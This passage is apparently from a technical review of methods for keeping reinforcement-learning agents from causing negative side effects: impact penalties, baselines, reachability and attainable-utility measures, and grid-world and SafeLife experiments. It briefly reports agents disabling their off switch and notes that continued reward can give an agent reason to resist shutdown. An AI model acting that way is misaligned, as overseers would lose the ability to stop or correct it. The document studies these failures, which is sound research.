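The agent could also ask the user which side effects are allowed. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018), in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, describe the world by features, such as whether a carpet is clean or a door is open. The agent knows that it may change some features and must not change others. It treats changing the rest as forbidden until the user gives permission.

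To avoid pestering the user, the agent first works out which answers could affect its plans. In one example, a robot has to turn off a switch:

1. The robot plans as if it could change every unknown feature. The quickest route crosses a carpet and would dirty it, so the carpet is worth asking about.
2. It plans again with the carpet forbidden. The best route now moves a box and opens a door, so it adds both to the list.
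3. It continues to forbid combinations of the listed features and plan again until it finds no new ones.

Another box and another door appear in none of these plans, so the robot does not ask about them. In the worst case, though, each additional relevant feature doubles the number of plans the robot has to compute.

If the robot can ask only a few questions, it chooses them to minimise its greatest possible regret. Suppose it can ask only one, and its safe route is worth 2, a route over the carpet 10 and a route through the door 6. If it asks about the carpet, the worst case is that only the door was allowed, so it earns 2 instead of 6, a regret of 4. If it asks about the door, the worst case is that only the carpet was allowed, so it earns 2 instead of 10, a regret of 8. It therefore asks about the carpet.

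Sometimes an agent starts without a policy it knows to be safe. For that case, Zhang, Durfee and Singh's *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (2020) looks for a way for the agent to find a safe policy, or prove that none exists, by asking about as few side effects as possible.

Asking the user works well in the chemical plant case if the user knows which waste is toxic. But the method assumes the agent has a complete model of its world. If that model does not include the cat, the robot cannot ask whether an open door will let the cat escape.

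### Learning a penalty from human feedback

People can also correct an agent after they see it cause a side effect. In an example from *Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (2022), an agent dirties a rug by pushing a box over it, because the agent's model contains no penalty for doing so. Feedback can supply the missing penalty even if the agent cannot perceive the dirt.

*Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020), a survey by Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, describes a way to use such a penalty without a scale factor. The designer sets a slack, the amount of task reward the agent may give up, and the agent chooses the policy with the fewest side effects within that slack. For the cleaning robot in the earlier example, the route through the vase was worth 8.1 and the detour about 6.56. With a slack of 10 per cent, the robot must earn at least 7.29,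 so it breaks the vase. With 20 per cent, it needs only 6.48 and can take the detour.

With either slack, the cook also makes the omelette that earns only 1.2, which did not happen with any scale factor above 5. But the agent then has to do nearly all of its task even when every way of doing it causes terrible damage. The survey recommends learned penalties for side effects that are undesirable but not critical to safety.

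Feedback takes people's time, so recent work tries to use it efficiently. *Adaptive querying for reward learning from human feedback* (Anand, Nwagwu and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that chooses both when to ask for feedback and what form it should take. A person might give a detailed correction when the robot is near a fragile vase, but only a quick yes or no during a routine movement. The robot groups similar situations and asks more often about groups where it has already found side effects. It picks the form of feedback that should teach it most, allowing for the effort involved and the chance that the person will not answer. It then turns what it has learned into a penalty for side effects.

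Anand and colleagues tested the method in simulation, in a pilot study with 12 people and on a robot arm with 30 people. They report that the method learned to avoid undesirable behaviour from relatively little feedback. Their definition of a side effect covers only immediate effects, so a cat escaping an hour after the robot leaves a door open would not count.

Sometimes it is easier to change the surroundings than to teach the agent. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2021), in *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping*, had people make small adjustments that reduced side effects without interfering with the task. For example, a user might roll up a rug. This method requires the user to know what the agent is likely to damage.

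Feedback can also be wrong. *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning* (Shaheen, West and Zhang, 2026) shows that it can reflect people's false beliefs about how the world works as well as their preferences. Suppose a user wrongly believes that a rug is waterproof and lets a robot drag a wet mop across it. A standard learning method could infer that the user does not mind ruining the rug.

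Krakovna and colleagues doubted that agents would learn from human oversight to avoid side effects in general, since this depends on how varied the training situations are. They expected a built-in penalty to be more reliable, and suggested combining it with oversight to reduce the feedback needed. Lindner and colleagues propose one such combination, in which a high impact score prompts the agent to ask its designer for guidance. This works only if the score is high in the right cases. At the chemical plant, with a threshold of 3 kilograms of waste, the agent would ask about the oxygen but release the toxic waste without asking.

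## The baseline: what the agent's effects are compared with

An impact penalty compares the actual state of the world with a baseline. For the chemical plant, the baseline was an idle plant, and for the agent that broke the toy train, it was the room as the agent found it. These baselines create different incentives, and a poor choice can lead an agent to do damage it would not have done without a penalty.

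### The starting state

The simplest baseline is the state of the world when the agent starts. It works well if only the agent causes change, as when a robot crosses a room that is empty except for a vase. But clocks move, food goes off and people do things, and the penalty counts these changes too.

Krakovna and colleagues illustrate the problem with a small grid world based on a conveyor-belt sushi restaurant. The belt carries a dish one square to the right after each of the agent's actions, and a hungry person eats the dish if it reaches the end. The agent earns a reward for reaching a goal square, which takes the same number of steps whether or not it knocks the dish off the belt on the way. Once the person has eaten the sushi, the world can never return to its starting state. The agent can avoid the resulting penalty by knocking the dish off the belt, which stops the person from eating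 it.

This behaviour is called interference. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, give an exact test for it. Set the task reward to zero, so that the agent cares only about the penalty, and let W_π(s₀) be the value of policy π from the starting state s₀. If π′ is the baseline policy, such as doing nothing, there is an incentive to interfere when some policy π has

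W_π(s₀) > W_π′(s₀).

An agent with no task should have no reason to do anything. In the restaurant example it does, because removing the dish leads to a smaller penalty than standing still. The toy train and the random patterns in SafeLife broke for the same reason.

### Inaction since the start

A second baseline is the state the world would be in now if the agent had done nothing since the start. Armstrong and Levinstein imagined a world in which nobody ever switched the agent on. Later researchers mostly suppose that the agent had chosen a no-op, an action that does nothing, at every step. The two versions can differ because even an idle robot may be blocking someone's way.

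This baseline removes the incentive to take the sushi. The person eats the dish in both the real world and the imagined one, so there is no deviation. But the baseline creates a new problem when the agent's task is to prevent something.

In another of the grid worlds, a vase on a conveyor belt will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns 50 for taking it off. Suppose that the agent has 18 steps left after the rescue and that the penalty is 2 for each step on which the two worlds differ. If the agent leaves the vase off the belt, it ends up with 50 − 36 = 14. If it puts the vase back and the vase breaks four steps after the rescue, the vase is then broken in both worlds, so the penalty applies for only four steps and the agent ends up with 50 − 8 = 42.

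Researchers call it offsetting when an agent collects its reward and then undoes its work. According to Lindner and colleagues, this happens because designers usually reward a sign that the task is complete, such as the vase leaving the belt, but not the consequences that made the task worth doing, such as having an unbroken vase. The penalty therefore applies to those consequences with no reward to outweigh it.

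### Inaction at the last step

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced a third baseline, stepwise inaction, to remove this incentive. It compares the actual state with the state that would have followed if the agent had skipped only its last action. The agent is penalized for the rescue once, when it also collects the reward, which leaves it with 48 in the example above. On the next step, the baseline already contains a rescued vase, so leaving the vase alone incurs no penalty, while putting it back would incur a second one.

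Turner and colleagues point out that each baseline rests on a different assumption about how the world comes to suit people. Using the starting state assumes that people have already arranged things well. Using inaction since the start assumes that processes already under way will arrange them well. Using stepwise inaction assumes that people and other processes keep adjusting to what the agent does.

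However, stepwise inaction misses delayed effects. Suppose an agent drops a vase from a tall building. One step later, the vase is still falling and intact. By the time it hits the ground, it would have broken even if the agent had done nothing on that step, so the baseline includes the broken vase and the agent is never penalized for it.

The remedy is to simulate two futures, called inaction rollouts. One starts from the state after the action and the other from the state after a no-op, and the agent does nothing further in either. The vase breaks in the first and stays whole in the second, and the penalty depends on the difference.

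Turner and colleagues compare the two futures at a single later step, which misses anything that happens after it. Krakovna and colleagues instead compare them at every step, with less weight on later ones. If V(s) is a score for state s, the score for a whole future is

RV(s₀) = (1 − γ) × [V(s₀) + γV(s₁) + γ²V(s₂) + …],

where s₀ is now the state from which the simulation starts and s₁, s₂ and so on are the states that follow if the agent does nothing. Suppose that V is 1 while the vase is whole and 0 afterwards, and that γ is 0.9. If the vase breaks two steps after the simulation starts, that future scores 0.1 × (1 + 0.9) = 0.19, against 1 for the future in which the agent never dropped it. The difference is 0.81. If the vase takes 20 steps to break, the difference is only about 0.12, so harm in the distant future still costs the agent little.

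The simulated agent must do nothing for the whole simulation, as an example from Turner and colleagues shows. An agent will be shut down unless it disables its off switch within two steps, and the penalty measures changes in how well it could pursue the goal of staying on. With a discount factor of 0.996, this measure is 250 if the agent disables the switch at once. It is 249 if the agent does nothing for one step, because it could still disable the switch on the next, so the penalty is only 1. If the agent does nothing throughout the simulation, it is shut down, and the penalty for disabling the switch rises to about 250. In their experiments, the version without rollouts (simulations of continued inaction) disabled the switch.

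Lindner and colleagues object that rollouts of this kind misjudge any action that needs a follow-up. A robot that jumps will appear to crash, because the simulation does not let it prepare for its landing. They suggest simulating the agent's current policy after the action instead. This would work for the jumping robot, but the penalty would then depend on the agent doing what the simulation assumed.

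### The sushi and vase experiments

Krakovna and colleagues tested all three baselines with several measures of deviation. Unreachability measures how hard it is to get back to the baseline state, relative reachability measures the average loss in the agent's ability to reach states, and attainable utility measures changes in how well the agent could pursue various goals. Some versions discounted states that take longer to reach, and some counted gains as well as losses.

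The agent was a tabular learner, which stores a separate value for each action in each state. It explored less and less over 9,000 episodes and not at all in the last 1,000. The researchers gave it a perfect model of what would happen if it did nothing and, for each penalty, used the best of the eight scales they tried. They averaged the results over 20 random seeds and scaled them so that 1 meant the best possible behaviour and 0 meant the behaviour they wanted to avoid.

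| Baseline | Sushi: does the agent take the dish? | Vase: does the agent put it back? |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Yes with relative reachability and attainable utility, no with unreachability | No with any measure |
| Inaction since the start | No with any measure | Yes with most measures |
| Stepwise inaction, with rollouts | No with any measure | No with any measure |

Unreachability passed the sushi test only because the penalty had no effect on the agent's choices. The agent could not return to the starting state whatever it did, so the penalty was always at its maximum.

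In the vase test, the baseline of inaction since the start worked with undiscounted measures that counted only losses. The agent could always put the vase back on the belt, so taking it off lost nothing and created no penalty that putting it back would remove. With every measure that also counted gains, the agent put the vase back. With one discounted version of attainable utility that counted only losses, the agent avoided this some of the time, which the researchers attributed to incomplete learning.

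An agent with no penalty scored 0.8 with the sushi and 0.98 with the vase, so these two worlds test whether a penalty introduces bad behaviour and are of little use for testing whether it prevents any. Tuning the penalty's scale could not fix the failed combinations, because even a tiny penalty can determine what the agent does when both routes past the sushi are equally long, or when it has rescued the vase and has no reward left to earn. With a penalty of 0.1 per step in the earlier example, putting the vase back is worth 49.6 and leaving it is worth 48.2.

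Turner and colleagues found the same pattern when they changed one part of their own method at a time. Their agent blocked a pallet that was on its way to a person when the baseline was the starting state, and it put the vase back when the baseline was inaction since the start. The full method, which uses stepwise inaction and rollouts, passed all five of their tests. This is useful confirmation from a different group, although they borrowed the vase test from Krakovna and colleagues, and their agent also had a perfect model.

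Later experiments relaxed that last condition. In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues rewarded an agent for staying able to complete possible future tasks, using inaction from the start as the baseline to exclude tasks that would have become impossible anyway. The agent learned the effects of doing nothing by trying it, and assumed that nothing would change in states where it had not yet tried. In these grid worlds, this method worked about as well as an exact model. The agent interfered with the sushi in every episode without the baseline and in none with it. When a small neural network estimated the values, the agent interfered an average of 0.64 times per episode without the baseline and 0.05 times with it.

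### Should an agent undo its effects?

Turner and colleagues treated offsetting as a fault and designed their method to prevent it. In their factory example, a robot should not build a car and then immediately take it apart. But Krakovna and colleagues (2020) describe a case where people would want an agent to undo what it has done.

An agent has to go to the shop, and to leave the house it must open the front door. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. With stepwise inaction and rollouts, the following happens:

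1. The agent considers opening the door. The simulation shows that the vase will break if the agent then does nothing, so opening the door incurs a penalty.
2. The agent opens the door anyway, because it cannot do its task otherwise.
3. Now that the door is open, the broken vase is the default outcome. Leaving the door open costs nothing more, and closing it takes an extra step.

The agent has already been penalized for the vase, so it has no reason to save it. If the baseline were inaction since the start, the penalty would still compare the outcome with a house where the door is shut and the vase is whole, so the agent could avoid the penalty by closing the door behind it.

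Victoria Krakovna, posting as Vika (2020) on the forum LessWrong, gives a more dangerous example in *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*. A car accelerates towards its destination and then keeps a constant speed unless the agent intervenes. Further along the road, a pedestrian is crossing at a red light. The agent receives a penalty for the predicted collision when it accelerates, whether or not it later stops. After that, hitting the pedestrian is the default outcome, and the agent may even receive a further penalty for braking.

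Whether an agent should undo an effect depends on how the effect relates to the task. Lindner and colleagues distinguish between consequences of completing the task and states that are only a means to it. An agent that rescues a vase should leave it intact, because that was the purpose of the rescue, but it should close a door that it opened only to get out of the house. A baseline of inaction since the start encourages the agent to undo both effects, while a stepwise inaction baseline encourages it to undo neither.

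Krakovna and colleagues proposed in 2020 to return to the baseline of inaction since the start and let the task reward protect the results of the task. The agent would earn a reward in every state where the vase is safe, instead of a single reward for taking it off the belt. If that reward is 3 per step and the penalty is 2, the agent gains 1 per step by leaving the vase off the belt. They argue that this is fair to ask of designers, since they only have to specify the task, not list everything the agent should avoid.

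Lindner and colleagues raise three objections:

- A completed task can have bad side effects of its own, and a reward high enough to prevent undoing may also be high enough to make the agent ignore them. If the only place for the rescued vase is in front of a fire exit, the reward also pays for blocking the exit.
- Many tasks have no point at which they are complete. A robot that keeps a building clean earns its reward bit by bit.
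- An agent that keeps earning after it has finished has a reason to prevent people from switching it off.

The last objection seems the most serious, because a change meant to solve a problem with vases gives the agent a new motive to resist control.

Vika suggests another option for tasks with occasional rewards. The imagined world runs from the start of the task, but restarts from the current state whenever the agent receives a reward. When the agent rescues the vase, the baseline restarts with the vase off the belt, so the agent has no reason to put it back. Opening the front door earns no reward, so the door stays shut in the baseline and the agent has a reason to close it. The method would still need rollouts at each restart and at the end, because otherwise the agent could escape the penalty for delayed effects by collecting a reward before they happened. If rewards came at every step,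 the method would become stepwise inaction, and the agent would again have no reason to close the door.

Lindner and colleagues propose using a causal graph, a diagram of which events cause which others. The agent would leave alone whatever follows from reaching its goal and be free to undo the rest. They leave open how this would work for tasks without a distinct goal, and somebody would also have to supply the graph.

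*Low-impact agency* (2023), a review of the field, suggests that an incentive to undo recent effects may be useful, but that an incentive to undo old ones is dangerous because people will have made decisions that rely on them. For example, it is helpful for a robot to close a door ten seconds after opening it, but removing a footbridge ten years after building it could strand people who have since moved to the other side. The review considers a compromise baseline that looks back over a limited period, but this would also miss effects that took longer than that period to appear.

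### When doing nothing is dangerous

All of these proposals still compare the agent with one that does nothing, which is a strange standard for a driver on a bend, because the car would leave the road if the driver did nothing. Krakovna and colleagues note that an agent on a winding road would incur no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash in the baseline would have spilled it anyway. The same is true of any other damage the crash would have caused. If the penalty counts every difference from the baseline, and not just losses, the agent would even be penalized for staying on the road.

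A baseline in which the agent has done nothing since the start avoids the crash if the car was parked when the agent took over. But Lindner and colleagues point out that a person might hand over control at speed on a motorway, and then this baseline includes a crash too.

Researchers disagree about what a baseline is for. Lindner and colleagues say that it should represent a safe policy. Krakovna and colleagues wrote in 2020 that it should represent what happens by default, good or bad, so that the agent is not held responsible for things it did not cause. This makes sense in the sushi restaurant, where the person would have eaten the dish without the agent, but less sense in the middle of a bend, because the agent drove the car there and would have caused the crash.

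One reply is to replace inaction with a policy that experts know to be safe, such as following the road at a moderate speed. Lindner and colleagues warn that designing such a policy takes time and is not always feasible. It also gives up some of the generality that made impact penalties attractive, since a surgical robot can't use a policy for following the road. In a comment on Vika's post, Turner suggested training a simpler, "dumber" policy to represent what normally happens. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a proposal by Kosoy to use the expected performance of an agent that always delegates to a human as the standard. Kosoy's standard is a reference point for performance, not for side effects, but if a competent driver is available, handing over control in the middle of a bend is much safer than letting go of the wheel.

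Few experiments have tested these replies as baselines for an impact penalty. The 2020 method accepts any baseline policy, but its experiments used only inaction, and the paper leaves the choice of policy to future work. SOOPER used a cautious policy on a real race car to take over when the agent might violate its safety constraint, not to measure side effects. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) still chose stepwise inaction, because with that baseline the agent is penalised only once for each action and not at all for doing nothing.

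### When every action changes everything

Another difficulty is that small actions can have large and unpredictable consequences. In an example from *Low-impact agency*, someone lifts a finger, which slightly alters the weather. The change in weather delays a conception by a few seconds, so a different person is born. Whichever form of inaction the designer chose as the baseline, the world in which the agent acted will eventually differ in countless ways from the world in which it did not.

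This can stop an agent from acting at all. Suppose that every trip across the room changes next month's weather, which counts as a deviation of 100, and that breaking a vase on the way adds 0.2. If a trip earns 10, the agent will make it only if the penalty's scale factor is below 0.1. At that setting, breaking the vase adds less than 0.02 to the penalty, which gives the agent little reason to avoid it.

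Lindner and colleagues add that how much the penalty hinders the agent depends on which actions have chaotic effects. If only unusual actions do, such as firing a weapon, a large penalty on them hardly interferes with ordinary work. But if moving about has such effects, the penalty leads the agent to do nothing.

Armstrong and Levinstein suggested describing the world in less detail. An agent that forecasts online sales, for instance, does not need to model each customer separately. Lindner and colleagues reply that broad features such as the weather can also be chaotic, and that an advanced agent might work out a more detailed description because it would predict better with one.

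A more promising reply, also from Armstrong and Levinstein, is to compare probabilities instead of single courses of events. In the version Lindner and colleagues describe, the agent estimates how likely each state is under its own actions and under the baseline's, averaging over all outside disturbances. The penalty depends on how much the two sets of probabilities differ. Suppose the chance of rain on a given day next month is 40 per cent whether or not the robot crosses the room. A single simulation of each world might show rain in one and sunshine in the other, but the probabilities are equal, so the weather adds nothing to the penalty. If crossing by the shortest route reduces the vase's chance of survival from 99 per cent to zero, that difference does add to the penalty.

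Comparing averages can miss both interference and damage by the agent. In an example from the 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues, a person walks into a room and has a 10 per cent chance of knocking over a vase. The agent should neither stop the person from knocking it over nor break it itself. But an agent that always stopped the person, and then broke the vase itself one time in ten, would leave the vase with a 90 per cent chance of survival, the same as if the agent had done nothing.

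For this reason, the paper favors comparing the agent with one specific alternative in which chance events turn out the same way. Researchers can arrange this in a simulator by reusing the random numbers. The paper says it is unclear how to do this outside a simulator, and in a chaotic world, comparing with a single alternative makes the agent freeze.

In 2021, Lindner and colleagues knew of no impact penalty that compared probabilities in this way, and no implementation seems to have appeared since. Penalties based on expected values do so in part, because an expected value averages over chance. The 2025 method, for example, compares the estimated value of acting with that of doing nothing. It can ignore the weather if the weather makes no difference on average to the values it tracks, so the choice of those values matters a great deal.

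## Measuring how far the agent has changed the world

After choosing a baseline, the designer still needs a deviation measure for the penalty. Some measures compare the actual world with the baseline directly. Others compare what the agent could later do in each, because serious damage usually removes options.

### Comparing features of the world

The simplest measure describes the world by a list of features, such as the position of each box, and adds up the differences:

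d(s_t, b_t) = |f₁(s_t) − f₁(b_t)| + |f₂(s_t) − f₂(b_t)| + …,

where f₁(s) is the value of the first feature in state s, and so on. This is cheap to compute, but it ignores whether the agent can undo a change. Pushing a box one square across an open floor counts as 1, and so does pushing it one square into a corner from which nobody can get it out.

Armstrong and Levinstein had much more powerful systems in mind. They suggest describing the whole world with millions or even billions of variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night at the South Pole and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. They call this approach "twenty billion questions". The individual variables hardly matter, but Armstrong and Levinstein hope that an AI system could not gain great power without disturbing some of them. They also hope that loopholes become much harder to find as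 the list grows, because the system has to satisfy every constraint at once.

Designers would leave out variables that directly reveal whether the system is on, such as its own electricity consumption, although they could include the consumption of the whole county. They would not have to measure anything, since the system estimates the values itself. If v is one complete set of answers, the impact is the largest difference that switching the system on makes to the probability of any such set:

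R = max over v of |P(v | on) − P(v | off)|.

This formula becomes less sensitive as the number of questions grows. Suppose there are 20 yes-or-no questions, and each answer is an independent coin toss if the system stays off. Each complete set of answers then has a probability of about one in a million. If the system takes control of ten answers, the most likely sets have a probability of about one in a thousand, so R is only about 0.001. R approaches 1 only when the system controls nearly every answer. Comparing the questions one at a time would avoid this problem, because the probability of each controlled answer rises from 0.5 to 1, but it would miss changes in the correlations between answers. Armstrong and Levinstein mention that "softer" versions of the maximum might also work.

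They also describe a version that replaces the questions with a large set of utility functions, each of which scores futures by some standard. The impact is then the largest change the system makes to the expected score on any of these functions. They want the set to cover roughly everything people care about.

### Comparing what the agent can reach

A measure can instead use the agent's abilities. Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of state y from state x as

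reach(x, y) = max over π of E[γᴺ],

where N is the number of steps the agent needs to get from x to y under policy π. The discount factor γ here need not be the one used for the task. If γ is 1, reachability is simply the best chance of ever arriving. If γ is 0.99, a state ten steps away has a reachability of 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90.

Unreachability applies this to the way back to the baseline:

d_UR(s_t, b_t) = 1 − reach(s_t, b_t).

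With γ = 1, the agent loses reward only for changes it may be unable to undo. With γ = 0.99, it also loses 0.10 for being ten steps from the baseline.

Every completely irreversible change receives the maximum penalty, 1. An agent that has to break eggs to make an omelette already receives this maximum, so setting the kitchen on fire would not increase its penalty. The penalty is also the same for breaking a hundred vases as for breaking one.

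Relative reachability fixes this by looking at every state, not just the baseline. It is the average loss in the agent's ability to reach states:

d_RR(s_t, b_t) = (1/n) × Σ max(reach(b_t, s) − reach(s_t, s), 0),

where the sum runs over all n states s of the world.

Suppose a world has 10 states, the agent could reach all 10 from the baseline, and γ is 1. One push of a box leaves 8 states reachable and another leaves 4. Relative reachability gives (10 − 8)/10 = 0.2 for the first push and (10 − 4)/10 = 0.6 for the second. If the agent can't undo either push, unreachability gives 1 for both.

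The maximum in the formula stops gains from cancelling losses. If an action closed off two states and opened up two others, the number of reachable states would stay the same, but the agent would still be penalised for the two it had lost. This is an advantage over penalising a drop in empowerment, a measure of how much control an agent has over its future. Krakovna and colleagues point out that an agent could replace the sushi on a conveyor belt with a vase and leave its empowerment unchanged.

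Relative reachability gives every state equal weight, although people care much more about some than others. It also ignores the rewards received on the way to a state, so a state one step away counts as easy to reach even if that step would incur a huge negative reward.

### Comparing how well the agent could pursue other goals

Being able to reach a state is only one kind of ability. Turner and colleagues use auxiliary goals, reward functions that the agent doesn't pursue but that help to measure its impact. If V_i(s) is the attainable utility of goal i, the total reward the agent could collect by pursuing that goal from state s onwards, the average change over m goals is

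d_AU(s_t, b_t) = (1/m) × Σ |V_i(b_t) − V_i(s_t)|.

Suppose there are two auxiliary goals and the agent could score 5 on each in the baseline. An action then raises the first score to 9 and leaves the second at 5. The penalty is (|5 − 9| + |5 − 5|)/2 = 2. A version that counts only losses replaces each absolute value with max(V_i(b_t) − V_i(s_t), 0). Neither score has fallen, so this penalty is 0.

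Turner and colleagues count gains partly because an agent that avoids being switched off keeps abilities it would otherwise have lost, and a measure that counts only losses does not penalise this. But Krakovna and colleagues warn that counting gains can also discourage desirable changes. If a robot mends a lift and can then reach more floors, the absolute version, which counts both gains and losses, penalises the repair.

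Turner and colleagues originally wrote the measure in a slightly different form, which compares an action a with the no-op:

penalty(s, a) = Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, no-op)| ÷ Σ Q_i(s, no-op),

where Q_i(s, a) is the attainable utility of goal i if the agent takes action a in state s and then pursues goal i. In the example this gives 4/10 = 0.4. The division is there because the units of a reward function are arbitrary. Doubling every auxiliary reward would double the attainable utilities without changing the best way to pursue any goal, and dividing by the total cancels the doubling.

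Relative reachability is roughly a special case of attainable utility, with one goal for each state and a reward of 1 for reaching it. Krakovna and colleagues write both in the general form Σ w_x × f(V_x(b_t) − V_x(s_t)). Here x ranges over states or goals, w_x is a weight, and f either keeps only losses or takes absolute values. The designer can choose f separately, so relative reachability can also count gains.

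### Rewarding the agent for keeping future tasks possible

In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues argued for protecting these abilities because people may want the agent to do something else afterwards in the same place. An agent that breaks a vase as a side effect of crossing a room can't later put flowers in it.

Their method imagines that the current task may end at any step, with probability 1 − γ, and that a new task then begins from wherever the agent has left things. Each possible task is to reach one particular state, and all n states are equally likely to be the target. The agent receives a bonus for how quickly it could complete the new task. If nothing happens by chance, the bonus is

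β × D × (1/n) × Σ γ^max(N_i(s_t), N_i(b_t)),

where N_i(s) is the number of steps from s to the target of task i. D is 1 at the end of the current task and 1 − γ before that, and β sets the importance of future tasks.

The maximum means that the agent has to wait for an imaginary second agent that starts from the baseline. Suppose γ = 0.9 and a target is three steps from the baseline. If the target is five steps from the actual state, it contributes 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59 to the sum instead of 0.9³ ≈ 0.73. If it is two steps from the actual state, it still contributes 0.73, so the agent gains nothing by improving on the baseline. A target that the baseline agent could never reach contributes nothing, which removes the reason to interfere with the sushi.

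The loss in the first case is 0.73 − 0.59 = 0.14, which equals the relative reachability penalty for that state. Krakovna and colleagues prove that the two methods create the same incentives in any world without chance events. The table applies the measures to the two pushes in the ten-state world.

| Measure | Push that leaves 8 states reachable | Push that leaves 4 | What the designer supplies |
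|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between features | Depends on how far the box moves | Depends on how far the box moves | A list of features and their units |
| Unreachability | 1 | 1 | A description of states |
| Relative reachability | 0.2 | 0.6 | A description of states, perhaps with weights |
| Attainable utility | Depends on the goals | Depends on the goals | A set of auxiliary goals |
| Future tasks, with γ close to 1 | A fifth of the final bonus lost | Three-fifths of the final bonus lost | A set of possible tasks |

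### The box experiment

Krakovna and colleagues tested the first reachability measures in 2018 on the box world from *AI Safety Gridworlds*, where the short path traps the box in a corner. On the longer path, the agent could push the box back, but it would then be standing on the other side of the box, so it could not restore the starting state exactly.

Unreachability therefore gave both pushes the maximum penalty, so the agent took the short path and scored 0 with every baseline, the same as an agent with no penalty. Relative reachability and attainable utility scored close to the maximum of 1 with every baseline, because pushing the box into the corner rules out every state in which the box is somewhere else.

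The test isolates one flaw clearly, but the method behind relative reachability does not suit larger worlds. The agent tracked whether it could get from each state to every other state. A world with 1,000 states has about a million such pairs, and a world with a billion states has about a billion billion. Krakovna and colleagues suggested using a sample of representative states instead.

### Random goals in small worlds

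Attainable utility requires only one set of values for each auxiliary goal, so the amount of computation depends on how many goals the designer needs. In their five small worlds, Turner and colleagues used 30 randomly chosen goals by default, each of which gave every state a reward between 0 and 1. They gave an agent 1 point for completing its task and subtracted 2 points for causing the side effect, but the agent did not observe this deduction.

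An ordinary learner pushed a crate into a corner in one world and bumped into a person in another. Agents with the attainable-utility penalty did neither, although none of their auxiliary goals involved crates or people. A version that learned everything by trial and error, without the perfect model that the full method uses, still passed four of the five tests. In the crate world, five random auxiliary goals were enough to keep the agent from pushing the crate into the corner.

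A simplified calculation suggests why so few goals can work. Suppose the agent in the ten-state world pursues any goal by going to the best state it can reach and staying there. With random rewards, each of the ten states is equally likely to be the best. The push that leaves four states reachable therefore has a 60 per cent chance of lowering the attainable utility of any one goal. The chance that it does so for at least one of five goals is 1 − 0.4⁵, or about 99 per cent. For the milder push, it is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 per cent.

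Turner and colleagues offer the more general explanation that abilities to achieve different goals tend to rise and fall together. A person who goes hiking will take longer to reach the airport, and a factory robot that spills paint makes every task that needs a clean floor harder. If the same kinds of damage hinder most goals, a few randomly chosen goals can stand in for the one people really have.

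The penalty must still be small enough that the agent gains by completing its task. In these worlds, reaching the target ended the episode, which reduced the attainable utility of every auxiliary goal to zero. The penalty, after division by the total, was therefore 1, and finishing the task was worth 1 − λ. The agent finished the task at the default λ of 0.67 but never did when λ was above 1.

Relative reachability passed only three of the five tests in this comparison. That is weak evidence against it, because Turner and colleagues ran it with a different baseline from their own and counted only losses. They expected it to pass all five if it used their baseline and their choice of which changes to count.

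### One goal in a world with billions of states

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) was the main test of whether attainable utility works at a larger scale. It used the SafeLife worlds, which have billions of states, compared with dozens in the small grid worlds. Each SafeLife level also has many opportunities for damage.

The agent sees a window of 25 by 25 cells and can move, create living cells or destroy them. Depending on the task, it earns reward for building grey patterns in marked areas or for removing red cells. It earns nothing for leaving green patterns alone. The side-effect score compares the green cells at the end of an episode with how they would have developed naturally. A perfect score is 0, and disturbing one pattern adds about 4.

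Random rewards for individual states are hopeless in a world of this size, because the agent would need far too much experience to learn how to pursue them. The researchers built a single auxiliary goal in another way:

1. The agent acted at random for 100,000 steps and recorded what it saw.
2. A neural network called an autoencoder learned to compress each image into a single number from which it could roughly reconstruct the image. That number became the auxiliary reward.
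3. For a million steps, a second network learned how well the agent could do at making the number high.
4. The agent then trained on its real task, with a penalty for each action that changed this ability compared with doing nothing.

The goal was not chosen for its meaning. The table compares the resulting agent with one trained with the same learning algorithm, PPO, but without a penalty. The last column describes an agent with a simple penalty on cells that differed from the starting state.

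| Task | Side effects, as a share of PPO's | Reward compared with PPO | Simple penalty compared with attainable utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 28% | Higher | Also few side effects; less reward |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same | Fewer side effects; less reward |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower | Fewer side effects; less reward |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% | Usually no reward at all |

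One arbitrary goal reduced side effects on every task and lowered the reward on only one of them. The higher rewards were a surprise, because *SafeLife 1.0* had found that a penalty almost always reduced task performance. The researchers suspected that the penalty happened to guide learning in a helpful direction.

The simple penalty prevented side effects better on two of the three tasks where nothing changed by itself. Counting changed cells comes close to the hidden score in a static world, but the simple penalty failed when new cells kept appearing. It also penalized harmless changes more heavily, such as moving a crate that the agent could later put back, and this reduced the agent's reward.

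The result is less secure than it appears in the table. The researchers tested most agents on the same eight levels the agents had trained on. When every episode used a new level, an autoencoder that produced a single number lowered reward, but one that produced 16 numbers could still reduce side effects substantially without lowering reward. Performance also varied between sets of training levels.

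In SafeLife, the agent performed poorly with more than two auxiliary goals, although extra goals had reduced side effects in the small grid worlds. The researchers could not explain why. Raising the final scale factor from 0.1 to 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and at still higher values it stopped moving.

### Future tasks with boxes and coins

Krakovna and colleagues tested the future-task bonus in the same year by measuring side effects in four small worlds. Besides the vase and the box, they used two versions of the puzzle game Sokoban in which the agent had to collect coins. The agent could reach the coins faster by pushing boxes out of its way into places from which it could never retrieve them. Collected coins disappeared, so every solution involved some irreversible change. The table gives the average number of side effects per episode.

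| World | No bonus | Bonus for being able to return to the start | Future tasks, exact | Future tasks, estimated by a network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.12 |
| Box | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Two boxes and two coins | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.53 |
| Three boxes and three coins | 3 | 3 | Out of memory | 1.04 |

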